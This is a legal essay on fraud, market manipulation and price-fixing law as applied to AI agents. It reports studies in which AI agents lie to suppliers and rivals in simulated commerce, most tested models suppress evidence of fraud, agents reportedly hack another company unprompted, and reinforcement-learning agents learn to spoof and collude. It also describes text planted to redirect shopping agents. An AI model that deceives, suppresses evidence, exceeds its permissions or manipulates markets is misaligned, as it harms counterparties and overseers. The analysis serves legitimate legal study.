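The best figures on how often AI agents make false statements come from a competitive simulation in which about four agents share a market and email one another. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 of these emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that the emails contained false factual claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. False claims were the most common type. Misaligned emails appeared in every simulation, and about three-quarters of the agents sent them. An agent's odds of sending one were 65% higher after it had received one, and 58% higher when its stock was low. More capable models did not have higher rates of misaligned emails.

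Li and colleagues used both an AI judge and a program to identify false statements. The program compared claims about prices, stock and past actions with the simulator's records. The researchers also searched the agents' instructions for words about deception or collusion and found none in the 52 files they could read. Instructions that don't mention deception can still encourage it. For example, Andon Labs has told models in its tests to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which a human salesman might take as a hint to lie.

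Later models have behaved similarly. In Andon Labs' August 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers just $8.54 over six simulations, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer. But deception was not necessary for profit. In the competitive version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers, refunded every customer who asked and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded none.

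That difference between models may be the most useful finding for a court. A shop that chooses a model with a published record of inventing policies, and gives it a profit target and no rules about refunds, will struggle to claim that it never thought of the risk. But if nobody at the shop had read the tests, they show at most that the shop was negligent, because a careful buyer would have read them.

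The simulations are much weaker evidence of what the models intended. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate and thinks the models' reasoning logs can resemble a guilty mind. A log that contains a plan to lie is better evidence of intent than a false email alone, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that the business is not real, and small changes in wording can change its behaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes tests of twelve models acting as a company's purchasing bot, in which messages from employees could lead a law-abiding agent to break a regulation or a disobedient one to comply. A judge would hesitate to infer a settled purpose from such changeable behaviour, even if the law allowed software to have one.

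An agent's logs matter mainly as evidence about its owner, and only if the agent cannot tamper with them. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) put 16 models in a scenario where evidence of fraud and harm threatened a company's profits, and most of the models chose to suppress it. A company that wants to use logs to prove its innocence should store them where its agent cannot access them.

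Instructions that don't ask for a lie do not prove that the owner was innocent. In experiments where people could profit by misreporting dice rolls, they asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. An owner who tells an agent only to raise profits may never have thought about lying, or she may have chosen a vague instruction to avoid asking for a lie outright.

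## Fraud in which the deceived party is a machine

An AI agent can also be lied to. Suppose a hiker tells his AI agent to buy a waterproof rucksack for under $200. A seller has listed a bag as having passed a waterproofing test that it failed. The agent reads the listing and buys the bag for $180. The seller lied deliberately, so a court will easily find a guilty state of mind. But fraud has traditionally also required a victim who believed the lie, and the hiker never saw it.

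### The rule that nobody can deceive a machine

In 1903, the English judge Henry Buckley defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". Lawyers concluded that nobody could deceive a machine, because a machine has no beliefs.

For a long time, the rule that deception requires a human victim let few people escape conviction, because taking goods from a machine was still theft. In *R v Hands* (1887), the court upheld a conviction for stealing a cigarette from a vending machine by using a metal disc instead of a penny. But theft covers property, not services. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), a driver left an automatic car park without paying while someone else held up the barrier. The High Court upheld his acquittal on a deception charge and doubted that anyone could commit deception without a human mind to deceive. The gap widened as businesses moved online.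 A person who typed a stolen card number into an automated website to watch a film had taken no property and deceived no human.

Parliament closed the gap with the Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person commits fraud under section 2 if he dishonestly makes a representation that he knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intends to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. He can make the representation to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention. The Act also dropped the requirement that the lie succeed. The rucksack seller would be guilty as soon as he published the false test result to make sales, even if every AI agent ignored it.

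In 1986, Germany added a computer fraud offence alongside its existing fraud offence. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires a deception that causes a human to make a mistake and, as a result, give up something of value. Computer fraud, under section 263a, replaces the mistaken human with a data-processing operation. It punishes anyone who, for unlawful gain, causes a loss by influencing the operation's result through a faulty program, false or incomplete data, unauthorised use of data or other unauthorised interference. The maximum sentence for both offences is normally five years. If the hiker's agent pays by itself, the seller's false listing probably falls under section 263a. If the agent only recommends the bag and the hiker clicks "buy", a human has made the mistake and section 263 applies.

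To decide whether someone's use of data is unauthorised, German courts still ask whether it would have deceived a person doing the computer's job. In a 2001 case about cash machines, the Federal Court of Justice imagined a bank clerk who checks only what the machine checks. This test is workable for a cash machine, which checks a card, a code and a limit. An AI agent has no fixed list of checks, so nobody can say what a person in its place would have checked.

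### United States v. Eisenberg

American prosecutors usually charge online fraud as wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements or promises sent electronically. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that they need not prove that anyone relied on the falsehood, only that it was material, meaning capable of influencing the decision it was aimed at. The lack of a human recipient is therefore not an obvious obstacle, but two recent prosecutions in Manhattan ran into trouble over what counts as a falsehood when only software receives it.

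In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading platform that ran on self-executing code. He opened two accounts and used one to sell the other a huge position in a contract that tracked the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on the other exchanges where Mango's software got its prices, and drove the price up more than tenfold in about half an hour. The software counted his paper profit as collateral and let him borrow other users' deposits against it. The price collapsed and he did not repay the loans, though he later returned about $67 million in a deal with the platform's users.

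Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In April 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud because they had not proved a false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and Subramanian found no evidence that its "borrow" function required anyone to repay, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Prosecutors argued that by using the function, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it.

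It mattered to Subramanian that Eisenberg was dealing with software, though he did not revive the old English rule. A human lender who hears the word "borrow" understands a promise to repay. Eisenberg was like a homeowner who bids up the other houses on his street on the day the bank's program values his own. If a loan officer approved the mortgage, most people would call that fraud, because the homeowner knows what the officer will assume. Mango's program used only the prices it collected, and the judge would not attribute any further assumptions to it.

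WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court considered how Mango's software worked only when judging what Eisenberg did on Mango. The court judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. The ruling therefore does not establish that everything the code permits is lawful.

Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a December 2025 brief quoted by DL News, they argued that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans, and noted that humans controlled it and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. The user guide is the better argument, because it would give "borrow" its ordinary meaning whether a person or a machine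 received the request. The bank comparison is less helpful, because someone who lies to a bank's program usually enters a false figure, such as their income, and Eisenberg entered none. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

The second prosecution involved trading bots on Ethereum, a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in blocks. Some bots watch for other people's pending purchases, buy the same token just before a purchase goes through, and sell just after, once the purchase has raised the price. This practice, called a sandwich, costs ordinary users money.

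In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, proposed purchases of obscure tokens as bait for trading bots, which bought the tokens in anticipation. The brothers also ran validators, the computers that check transactions and propose new blocks. They used an invalid digital signature to exploit a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators run, which let them see the bots' orders early. Then they replaced their own purchases with sales. The bots had paid $25 million for nearly worthless tokens, and the trades took 12 seconds. According to Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, the bots apparently traded for three entities with humans behind them, but only one person, David Yakira, came forward as an alleged victim.

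After a three-week trial on wire fraud and related charges, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*. The defence asked Clarke to acquit them instead. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing at which prosecutors identified the switch from buying to selling and the invalid signature as the two deceptions. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that nothing in the bait transactions promised that they would appear in a particular order, and cited Eisenberg's acquittal.

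Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation and noted that they had not traded on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. In a passage that Pearl quotes, she explained that a validator's signature on a block identifies its proposer so that Ethereum's financial incentives can work. On that reading, the signature was not a promise to deal honestly with the bots. She expressly declined to decide whether their conduct was right, or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged.

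The case against the brothers is almost certainly over, because their jury deadlocked and the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury. Eisenberg's jury did reach a wire fraud verdict, which an appeals court could restore.

In October 2026, another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering involving $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Prosecutors alleged that he had exploited software bugs. His lawyer argued that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports, so that defence did not depend on whether exploiting a bug involves a lie.

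### False claims and planted instructions

In the two cryptocurrency cases, judges could reasonably disagree about what a button or a cryptographic signature communicates. An AI agent that shops for someone mostly avoids this difficulty because it reads ordinary language. If a product never passed a waterproofing test, the claim that it did is false whether a hiker or his software reads it. A seller who published that claim to make sales has made a material misrepresentation, and under *Neder* prosecutors don't have to prove that a human believed it.

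Text planted for an AI agent to read is harder to classify. Some of it makes a false claim, for example that the hiker has already approved a $200 warranty. But it may only instruct the agent to add the warranty, and an instruction is neither true nor false. Prosecutors would then have to argue that the seller presented the page as a product description and concealed the instruction. Courts do treat some concealment as fraud, which supports the argument, but a judge who reads wire fraud as narrowly as Clarke did might reject it. The English offence has the same weakness because it also requires a false representation.

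Section 263a looks better suited to planted instructions, because "other unauthorised interference" does not require a statement. A seller could still invoke the imaginary human and argue that no sane shop assistant would have obeyed the instructions. That defence would be perverse, since the seller wrote the text for software precisely because a human would have ignored it.

### Who relied?

The hiker's own claim for damages is more difficult than a prosecution, because civil fraud still requires justifiable reliance. He could argue that he relied on the listing through his AI agent. If the agent is his tool and its purchases count as his acts, the information that led to those purchases should count as information he acted on.

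In the English case *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), a dealer in discounted cars used a code meant for members of an airline pilots' association to place orders for people who were not members, and Renault's computer system applied the discount. Judge Richard Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that someone could make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, provided the machine was set up to treat the transaction differently if it received the correct information.

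American law also recognizes a form of reliance that doesn't require reading the false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors who had never seen a company's false statements claim that they relied on them through the market price. The Court presumed that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements about the company, including false ones. The hiker's connection to the lie is much closer, because his own agent was shown the listing.

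The hiker still has to show that the lie made a difference. Seymour's test suits a system that applies a discount whenever it receives a valid code, but an AI agent weighs many things and might have bought the bag anyway. The hiker has an advantage over a victim who made the purchase himself, because an agent's decision can be repeated. An expert could run the same agent a hundred times with the false test result and a hundred times without it, and compare how often it buys the bag. This works only if the model is still available and someone has kept a record of the original page and instructions.

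A buyer who relies on a seller's claims through software may also be treated as knowing everything else the software read. Suppose the agent saw three reviews complaining of wet socks and bought the bag anyway. The seller will argue that the hiker had access to the truth through his agent. If a human assistant had read the reviews, the law would generally treat the hiker as knowing what they contained. Applying the same rule to an AI agent seems awkward, since a company accused of fraud can say that nobody knew what was in its agent's unread logs.

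The two positions are compatible because scienter and reliance serve different purposes. Scienter is a reason to blame a defendant, so a court should not invent it. Reliance mainly connects a lie to a loss and excludes people the lie did not affect, and software can supply that connection without having a mind. A court should therefore consider the reviews when deciding whether the purchase was a reasonable response to the listing, but should not treat them as proof that the hiker knew the bag leaked. On this point, the reply that he relied through his agent is right, and the gap in civil fraud is small. But no American appeals court appears to have applied that argument to an AI agent.

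### Whether the reliance was reasonable

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* illustrates justifiable reliance with a one-eyed horse. A buyer who has seen the horse cannot complain that the seller called it sound, because the slightest inspection would have revealed the missing eye. The rule applies only if the buyer could have recognised the falsehood by using his senses.

AI agents and humans notice different things. The hiker's agent can compare four hundred listings in a minute, and it may notice that the test certificate belongs to a different bag, which almost no human shopper would check. The same agent may obey a planted sentence that a child would find suspicious. If a court asked only what a careful human would have noticed, it would excuse an agent for missing the mismatched certificate but fault it for obeying the planted sentence. If the court asked instead what a competent AI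 agent would have noticed, the standard would change with every new AI model, and the parties would need experts even for a dispute over a $180 bag.

The better approach is to look at what the seller was trying to exploit. American courts have often been generous to unusually trusting people when a swindler knowingly exploited their weakness. A seller who writes text to mislead AI agents has targeted a known weakness, so he should not be able to defend himself by calling the agent gullible. For an ordinary false listing written for everybody, courts can ask whether the falsehood would have been obvious to the hiker if he had seen the page himself. An owner who keeps using an agent after it has repeatedly fallen for the same trick deserves less sympathy.

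### Claims that no consumer sees

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act does not require an individual buyer's reliance, but its test for deception is also based on a human, the reasonable consumer. If the false test result appears only in text that software reads, the seller can argue that it misled no consumer.

This argument fails if the agent repeats the claim. An agent that tells the hiker "this one passed a waterproofing test" has passed the seller's lie on to a reasonable consumer, who has no way to know where it came from. The argument is stronger if the agent buys the bag and reports only the price. The hiker then has a false belief in a loose sense, because he expects the bag to be waterproof, but that expectation came from his own instruction, not from the seller.

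Courts dealt with a similar problem in trademark law when search engines were new. In *Brookfield Communications v. West Coast Entertainment* (1999), a video rental chain had used a rival's trademark in keywords that search engines read but visitors to its website did not normally see. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably infringed the trademark, because it diverted people who were looking for the rival. The court judged the practice by its effect on customers, even though software read the keywords, and the FTC could apply the same reasoning when the software is an AI agent.

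The FTC could also act without proving deception. Section 5 separately bans unfair practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can be substantial. Hikers cannot reasonably avoid harm from a claim they cannot see, and false test results benefit only the seller. Unfairness therefore fits text written only for AI agents better than deception does, and the FTC could use it without a new statute.

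Private buyers must use state consumer statutes instead, and their position is weaker because some of those statutes require reliance. The hiker's position is worst if the seller also used an AI agent. If that agent invented the waterproofing test, the hiker may persuade a court that he relied on the claim through his own agent and still lose his fraud suit, because no human on the seller's side knew the test was invented.

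## Market manipulation and price fixing

Spoofing is placing a large order to move a market while hoping that nobody will accept it. The order makes no false statement, but it can mislead the many trading programs that predict prices from the orders they see. US law bans spoofing, but the ban depends on what the trader intended. Price-fixing law requires an agreement between competitors. In experiments, software trained only to make money has learned to spoof a simulated market and to keep prices high alongside a rival, although no human intended the spoofing or agreed on the prices.

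### How spoofing works

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the highest bid for oil is $70.00 a barrel and the lowest asking price is $70.10. A trader owns ten futures contracts of 1,000 barrels each. She could sell them immediately at $70.00 a barrel, but instead she offers them at $70.10 and bids for another 500 contracts at $69.98. Other traders' programs interpret the bids as a surge in demand and predict that the price will rise, so one of them buys her ten contracts at $70.10. She then cancels her bids. She has made an extra ten cents a barrel on 10,000 barrels, or $1,000, and all of this can take less than a second.

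Her bids were real offers that anyone could have accepted while they stood, and she would then have had to buy the oil. Cancelling orders is also normal, because firms that continually offer to buy and sell must update their prices as the market moves. Spoofing differs from ordinary cancellation only in what the trader planned when she placed the order. Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has therefore defined it as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This ban covers futures and similar contracts. For shares, prosecutors use broader rules on fraud and manipulation.

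*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes guidance from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, that reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation". A firm that carelessly releases a program that floods the market with orders has therefore not spoofed, though it may have broken other rules.

### United States v. Coscia

The leading case involved programs that a human had designed for spoofing. In 2011, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs that placed small orders he wanted filled on one side of the market and large orders on the other. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in November 2015, and he received a 36-month sentence, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

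Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, gave the most damaging evidence. He testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" to "pump [the] market" (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). The design fitted this request, as the programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as any part of one was filled, or once the small order had gone through.

Coscia's trading record supported the same conclusion. LexBlog lists the figures that the appeals court relied on. Only 0.08% of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, and only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second. He accounted for 96% of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on another exchange.

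Coscia argued that honest traders also use orders that cancel automatically. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, rejected his appeal. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court answered that an honest trader cancels an order because of something that happens after she places it, whereas a spoofer never intends to fill it. A program that cancels an order because somebody has started to accept it is hard to explain unless the trader never intended to fill the order.

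### A program that learned to spoof

Byrd tested whether an honest developer could build a spoofer by accident. He filled a simulated stock market with 1,010 simple trading programs, ten of which predicted price moves from the order book. He added an agent that used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the highest reward. The reward was trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

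One version of the agent could only buy at the current price, sell or wait, and it made an average profit of $405 per simulated day. Another version could also place bids slightly below the market price and cancel them. It made $61,764 with the largest orders Byrd tested and more with most of the smaller ones. It had learned to buy shares, drive up the price with bids, and sell. Most of its profit came from the programs that read the order book. Byrd had also trained a detector on examples of deliberate spoofing. The detector scores a series of actions from 0 to 1, and it gave the restricted agent essentially zero and the unrestricted one 0.755.

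The experiment made the tactic easier to discover than it would be in reality, because the agent's short list of possible actions included every step. The other traders also followed fixed strategies and never learned to ignore the bait. More recent work suggests that agents can learn manipulation only in some conditions. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested an agent that had no model of how its trades would affect prices. The agent still learned profitable ways to manipulate prices from quite limited data when they were moderately volatile, but neither it nor a more traditional method found any when prices were highly volatile.

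Language models may behave differently from agents trained only to maximize profit. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) reported that, in 1,680 simulated sessions, two Claude models with legitimate trading tasks triggered alerts only for trading with themselves.

If Byrd's agent traded on a real exchange, prosecutors would have a trading record like Coscia's, but no testimony like Park's and no human-written cancellation rule. The record would show what the software did, but the statute requires an intent to cancel, and the owner may have intended only to make money. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies this as a key challenge for regulators when algorithms develop manipulative patterns by themselves.

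Even the trading record might be weaker evidence of spoofing. Byrd's agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, which he thinks happened when other traders filled the orders it had placed as bait. Coscia's programs cancelled their orders at the first sign of this. An owner could cite the losses as evidence that her agent's bids were genuine offers, even though the agent was spoofing less carefully than Coscia's programs did.

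But the owner's ignorance probably won't last long. Exchanges look for suspicious patterns and ask firms about them, and a trading firm normally watches its own results. Once a manager sees that almost none of the agent's large orders are filled and that it makes its money on the other side of the market, she knows what its future large orders are for. If she leaves the agent running, a jury could find that she intends the cancellations. The defence is most useful for the first days or weeks, or for an owner who did not look at the results and had no particular reason to.

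Byrd also used the detector during training to discourage spoofing, either by reducing the reward for suspicious actions or by making the agent less likely to choose them. Both methods brought the score below 0.1, and the agent still made about $20,000 a day. A firm that could have used these methods and didn't will struggle to describe its agent's spoofing as unavoidable. Failing to use them would be careless, but the ban on spoofing does not cover carelessness.

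### Losing money to move a benchmark

Some contracts pay according to a benchmark, a published price that exchanges or other firms calculate from recent trades. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train an agent solely to maximise profit in a simulated market where its earnings depended partly on a benchmark. The agent learned to give up trading profit to move the benchmark in its favour.

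Suppose an AI agent holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 100,000 units. By buying high and selling low, it loses $5,000 but raises the benchmark by $0.20 per unit. The contract then pays an extra $20,000, so the agent makes $15,000 overall. If the contract covered only 25,000 units, the gain would equal the loss. With a smaller contract, the trades would lose money overall, so an agent trained for profit would have no reason to make them.

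When a human trades this way, the losses are strong evidence of intent, because few people lose $5,000 on purpose unless they expect to gain more elsewhere. For software, the losses show only that training rewarded the combined result. The reward itself is better evidence, because somebody decided to count the benchmark contract and the trades together and may have realised what this would encourage. If one team at a bank holds the contract and another team's agent trades separately, with no information about the contract, the agent has nothing to gain from moving the benchmark.

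American law is slightly better suited to agents that manipulate closing prices than to agents that spoof. A traditional price manipulation claim requires proof of specific intent to create an artificial price. But the statute that bans spoofing also bans conduct that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when exchanges calculate many benchmark prices. A separate CFTC rule on manipulative devices also covers recklessness. An owner who knew that her agent could profit by distorting the closing price, and released it without limits, might be liable under either rule even if she did not want the distortion.

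### Judging an order by its signal

The European Union's main ban on market manipulation applies regardless of intent. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 defines manipulation to include any order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that fixes a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article mentions orders, cancellations and algorithmic trading strategies. A trader has a defence if she shows that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

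Byrd's agent would probably break this rule. It bid for shares it was not trying to buy, other programs treated the bids as a sign of demand, and the price rose. A regulator could prove all of this from the order book, without evidence of what the agent's owner intended. The maximum fine that national regulators can impose on a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

Intent still matters, because it is difficult to say what makes a signal misleading without it. A large bid withdrawn after a second is misleading if the bidder never wanted to buy, but not if she changed her mind because of news. Judging a human trader therefore depends on what she was thinking. A trained agent is easier to judge in this respect, because a regulator can replay similar market conditions and check whether the agent cancels its bids even when no news arrives.

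An EU directive adopted alongside the regulation requires member states to make manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and "committed intentionally". (Denmark and Britain, which was then a member, did not take part.) An owner who did not know that her agent was spoofing could therefore owe a large fine but would not usually face prison. This division seems sensible because the false signal harms other traders whatever the owner knew, but only an owner who meant to manipulate the market deserves a criminal record.

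Regulators applying the European test still have to identify the person behind the order. The regulation applies to people and companies, and assumes that someone placed the order or can answer for the software that did.

### The search for a substitute in the United States

In some cases, American regulators can already charge a firm with poor supervision instead of having to prove intent. Scopino, who worked for the CFTC but wrote in a personal capacity, examines CFTC Regulation 166.3, which requires registered firms to diligently supervise how their staff handle trading accounts. He applies this duty to the supervision of employees who set up, monitor and maintain automated trading systems. If nobody at the firm tested the agent or watched its orders, the CFTC could penalise the firm without proving that anyone intended to spoof. But the duty doesn't cover everyone who trades futures,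 because some traders don't have to register.

The CFTC held a public forum on AI and "agentic finance" on 28 October 2026, the first in a series it had announced in September (CFTC, 2026). CFTC chairman Michael Selig described a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he used it to ask whether the developer should have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the existing rules assume that regulators can identify each market participant and its role.

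Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might all trade in the same direction, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. But he thought they could give small traders and businesses risk-management tools that only large institutions have now. A later session considered whether and how the CFTC's rules should apply when agents trade on behalf of others, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The forum produced no rules. Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

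Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, is more concerned with intent. In a series of articles for Law360, he argues that securities law relies on being able to attribute conduct to humans and assess their intent and control. In a passage quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he writes that AI agents are in "direct collision" with such a system. In his article on manipulation, which covers spoofing and the limits of designing agents not to commit fraud, he writes that the doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", according to Davis Polk.

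Hall's separate article, *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, responds to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, without human instruction. Hall asks whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Davis Polk reports that he wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to develop the law through "trial-and-error enforcement", as they did with cryptocurrency.

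Hall is right that a court cannot fill this gap in the spoofing ban by interpretation, because the statute defines the offence by intent. But the gap is narrower than his question suggests. Recklessness is enough for some manipulation charges, a registered firm can be liable for poor supervision, and an owner who learns what her agent is doing soon loses the excuse that she didn't know. That leaves the unregistered owner who neither knew nor suspected anything, and it is not obvious that she should face more than an order to stop and repay her profit.

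### Price fixing needs an agreement

A price-fixing case starts with an agreement, not with one trader's intention. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, bans a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. If two shopkeepers agree over the phone to charge $110 for the same rucksack, they commit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. They commit no such crime if each only watches the other's website and matches its price, even if customers pay just as much.

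The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand a defendant's documents. The usual reason for this leniency is that a shop cannot help noticing its rival's price, and a judge could hardly order it to ignore that price when setting its own.

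High prices can survive without any agreement or communication between shops if each has learned that the other will retaliate against a price cut. Suppose two shops sell the same rucksack, which costs each of them $60. At $110, each sells 100 a week and makes $5,000. If one shop cuts its price to $100, it sells 180 and makes $7,200 that week. But if the other then starts a price war at $80, each sells 120 the following week and makes $2,400. The shop that cut its price first makes $9,600 over the two weeks, when it could have made $10,000 by keeping its price at $110.

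Competitors who agree to fix prices are liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace, where he and other sellers had agreed on prices and then written code to implement them. The law is harder to apply when no humans have agreed and the software learns by itself that rivals will retaliate against price cuts.

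### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can learn to collude in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the round before. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

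Each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a perfect cartel would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues scored the programs by dividing their profit above the competitive level by the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, so 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The two programs scored about 0.85. The score fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

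High prices alone might mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers tested them by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their original levels. The first cut was usually unprofitable. The programs had learned by trial and error the same retaliation that keeps the two rucksack shops at $110.

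Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied algorithmic collusion in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated several traders who know more about an asset's value than the rest of the market. If such traders compete, they should trade aggressively on their information, which moves the price towards the true value and reduces their profit. Traders that used reinforcement learning traded less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

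They did so for one of two reasons, depending on the market. In some markets, they learned to punish one another for trading aggressively, as in Calvano's experiment. In others, they all made the same learning mistake. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program would abandon the strategy and never discover that it was profitable on average. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". It would be very hard to describe as an agreement, because no program was responding to what another did, but it also made prices less informative for everyone else.

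### How realistic the experiments are

Q-learning programs like Calvano's typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. If two shops changed their prices once a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A shop could train its program in a simulation first, but *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) by Eschenbaum and colleagues found that cooperation tended to break down when programs competed against rivals they had not trained with.

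The choice of algorithm also affects how much pricing programs collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs ended up charging close to competitive prices when they also calculated what other prices would have earned. In a 2024 study that repeated the pricing experiments with more modern methods, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler found that simple Q-learning colluded more than deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. So the original result, though genuine, may not be typical of the software that companies use.

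The objection about speed largely does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market similar to Calvano's. Each agent saw the recent history of prices and sales, wrote notes to itself, and chose a price. Without any special training, the agents were charging well above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

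Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices they set. One prompt told them to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, while another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to high prices, but agents given the first prompt charged more. Some agents' notes included concerns about starting a price war. A jury would not see either prompt as an invitation to fix prices, and a shopkeeper could easily write the first, more harmful one without considering its effect.

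These experiments still use a few sellers in a stable market, often with the same model on both sides. Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, many of which seem to have adopted pricing software from about 2017. Stations with no local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting it. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This is what one would expect if the software reduced competition, but the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used it. The study also cannot show whether the programs learned to retaliate or only to stop undercutting.

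If two shops' separate agents learn to keep prices high, section 1 probably does not apply. The FTC could try section 5 of the FTC Act, which also bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. But in the *Ethyl* case of 1984, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let the agency apply section 5 to parallel pricing practices without further evidence, such as evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. Under that ruling, the FTC would again have to look for a state of mind, or argue that "the software chose it" is not a business reason.

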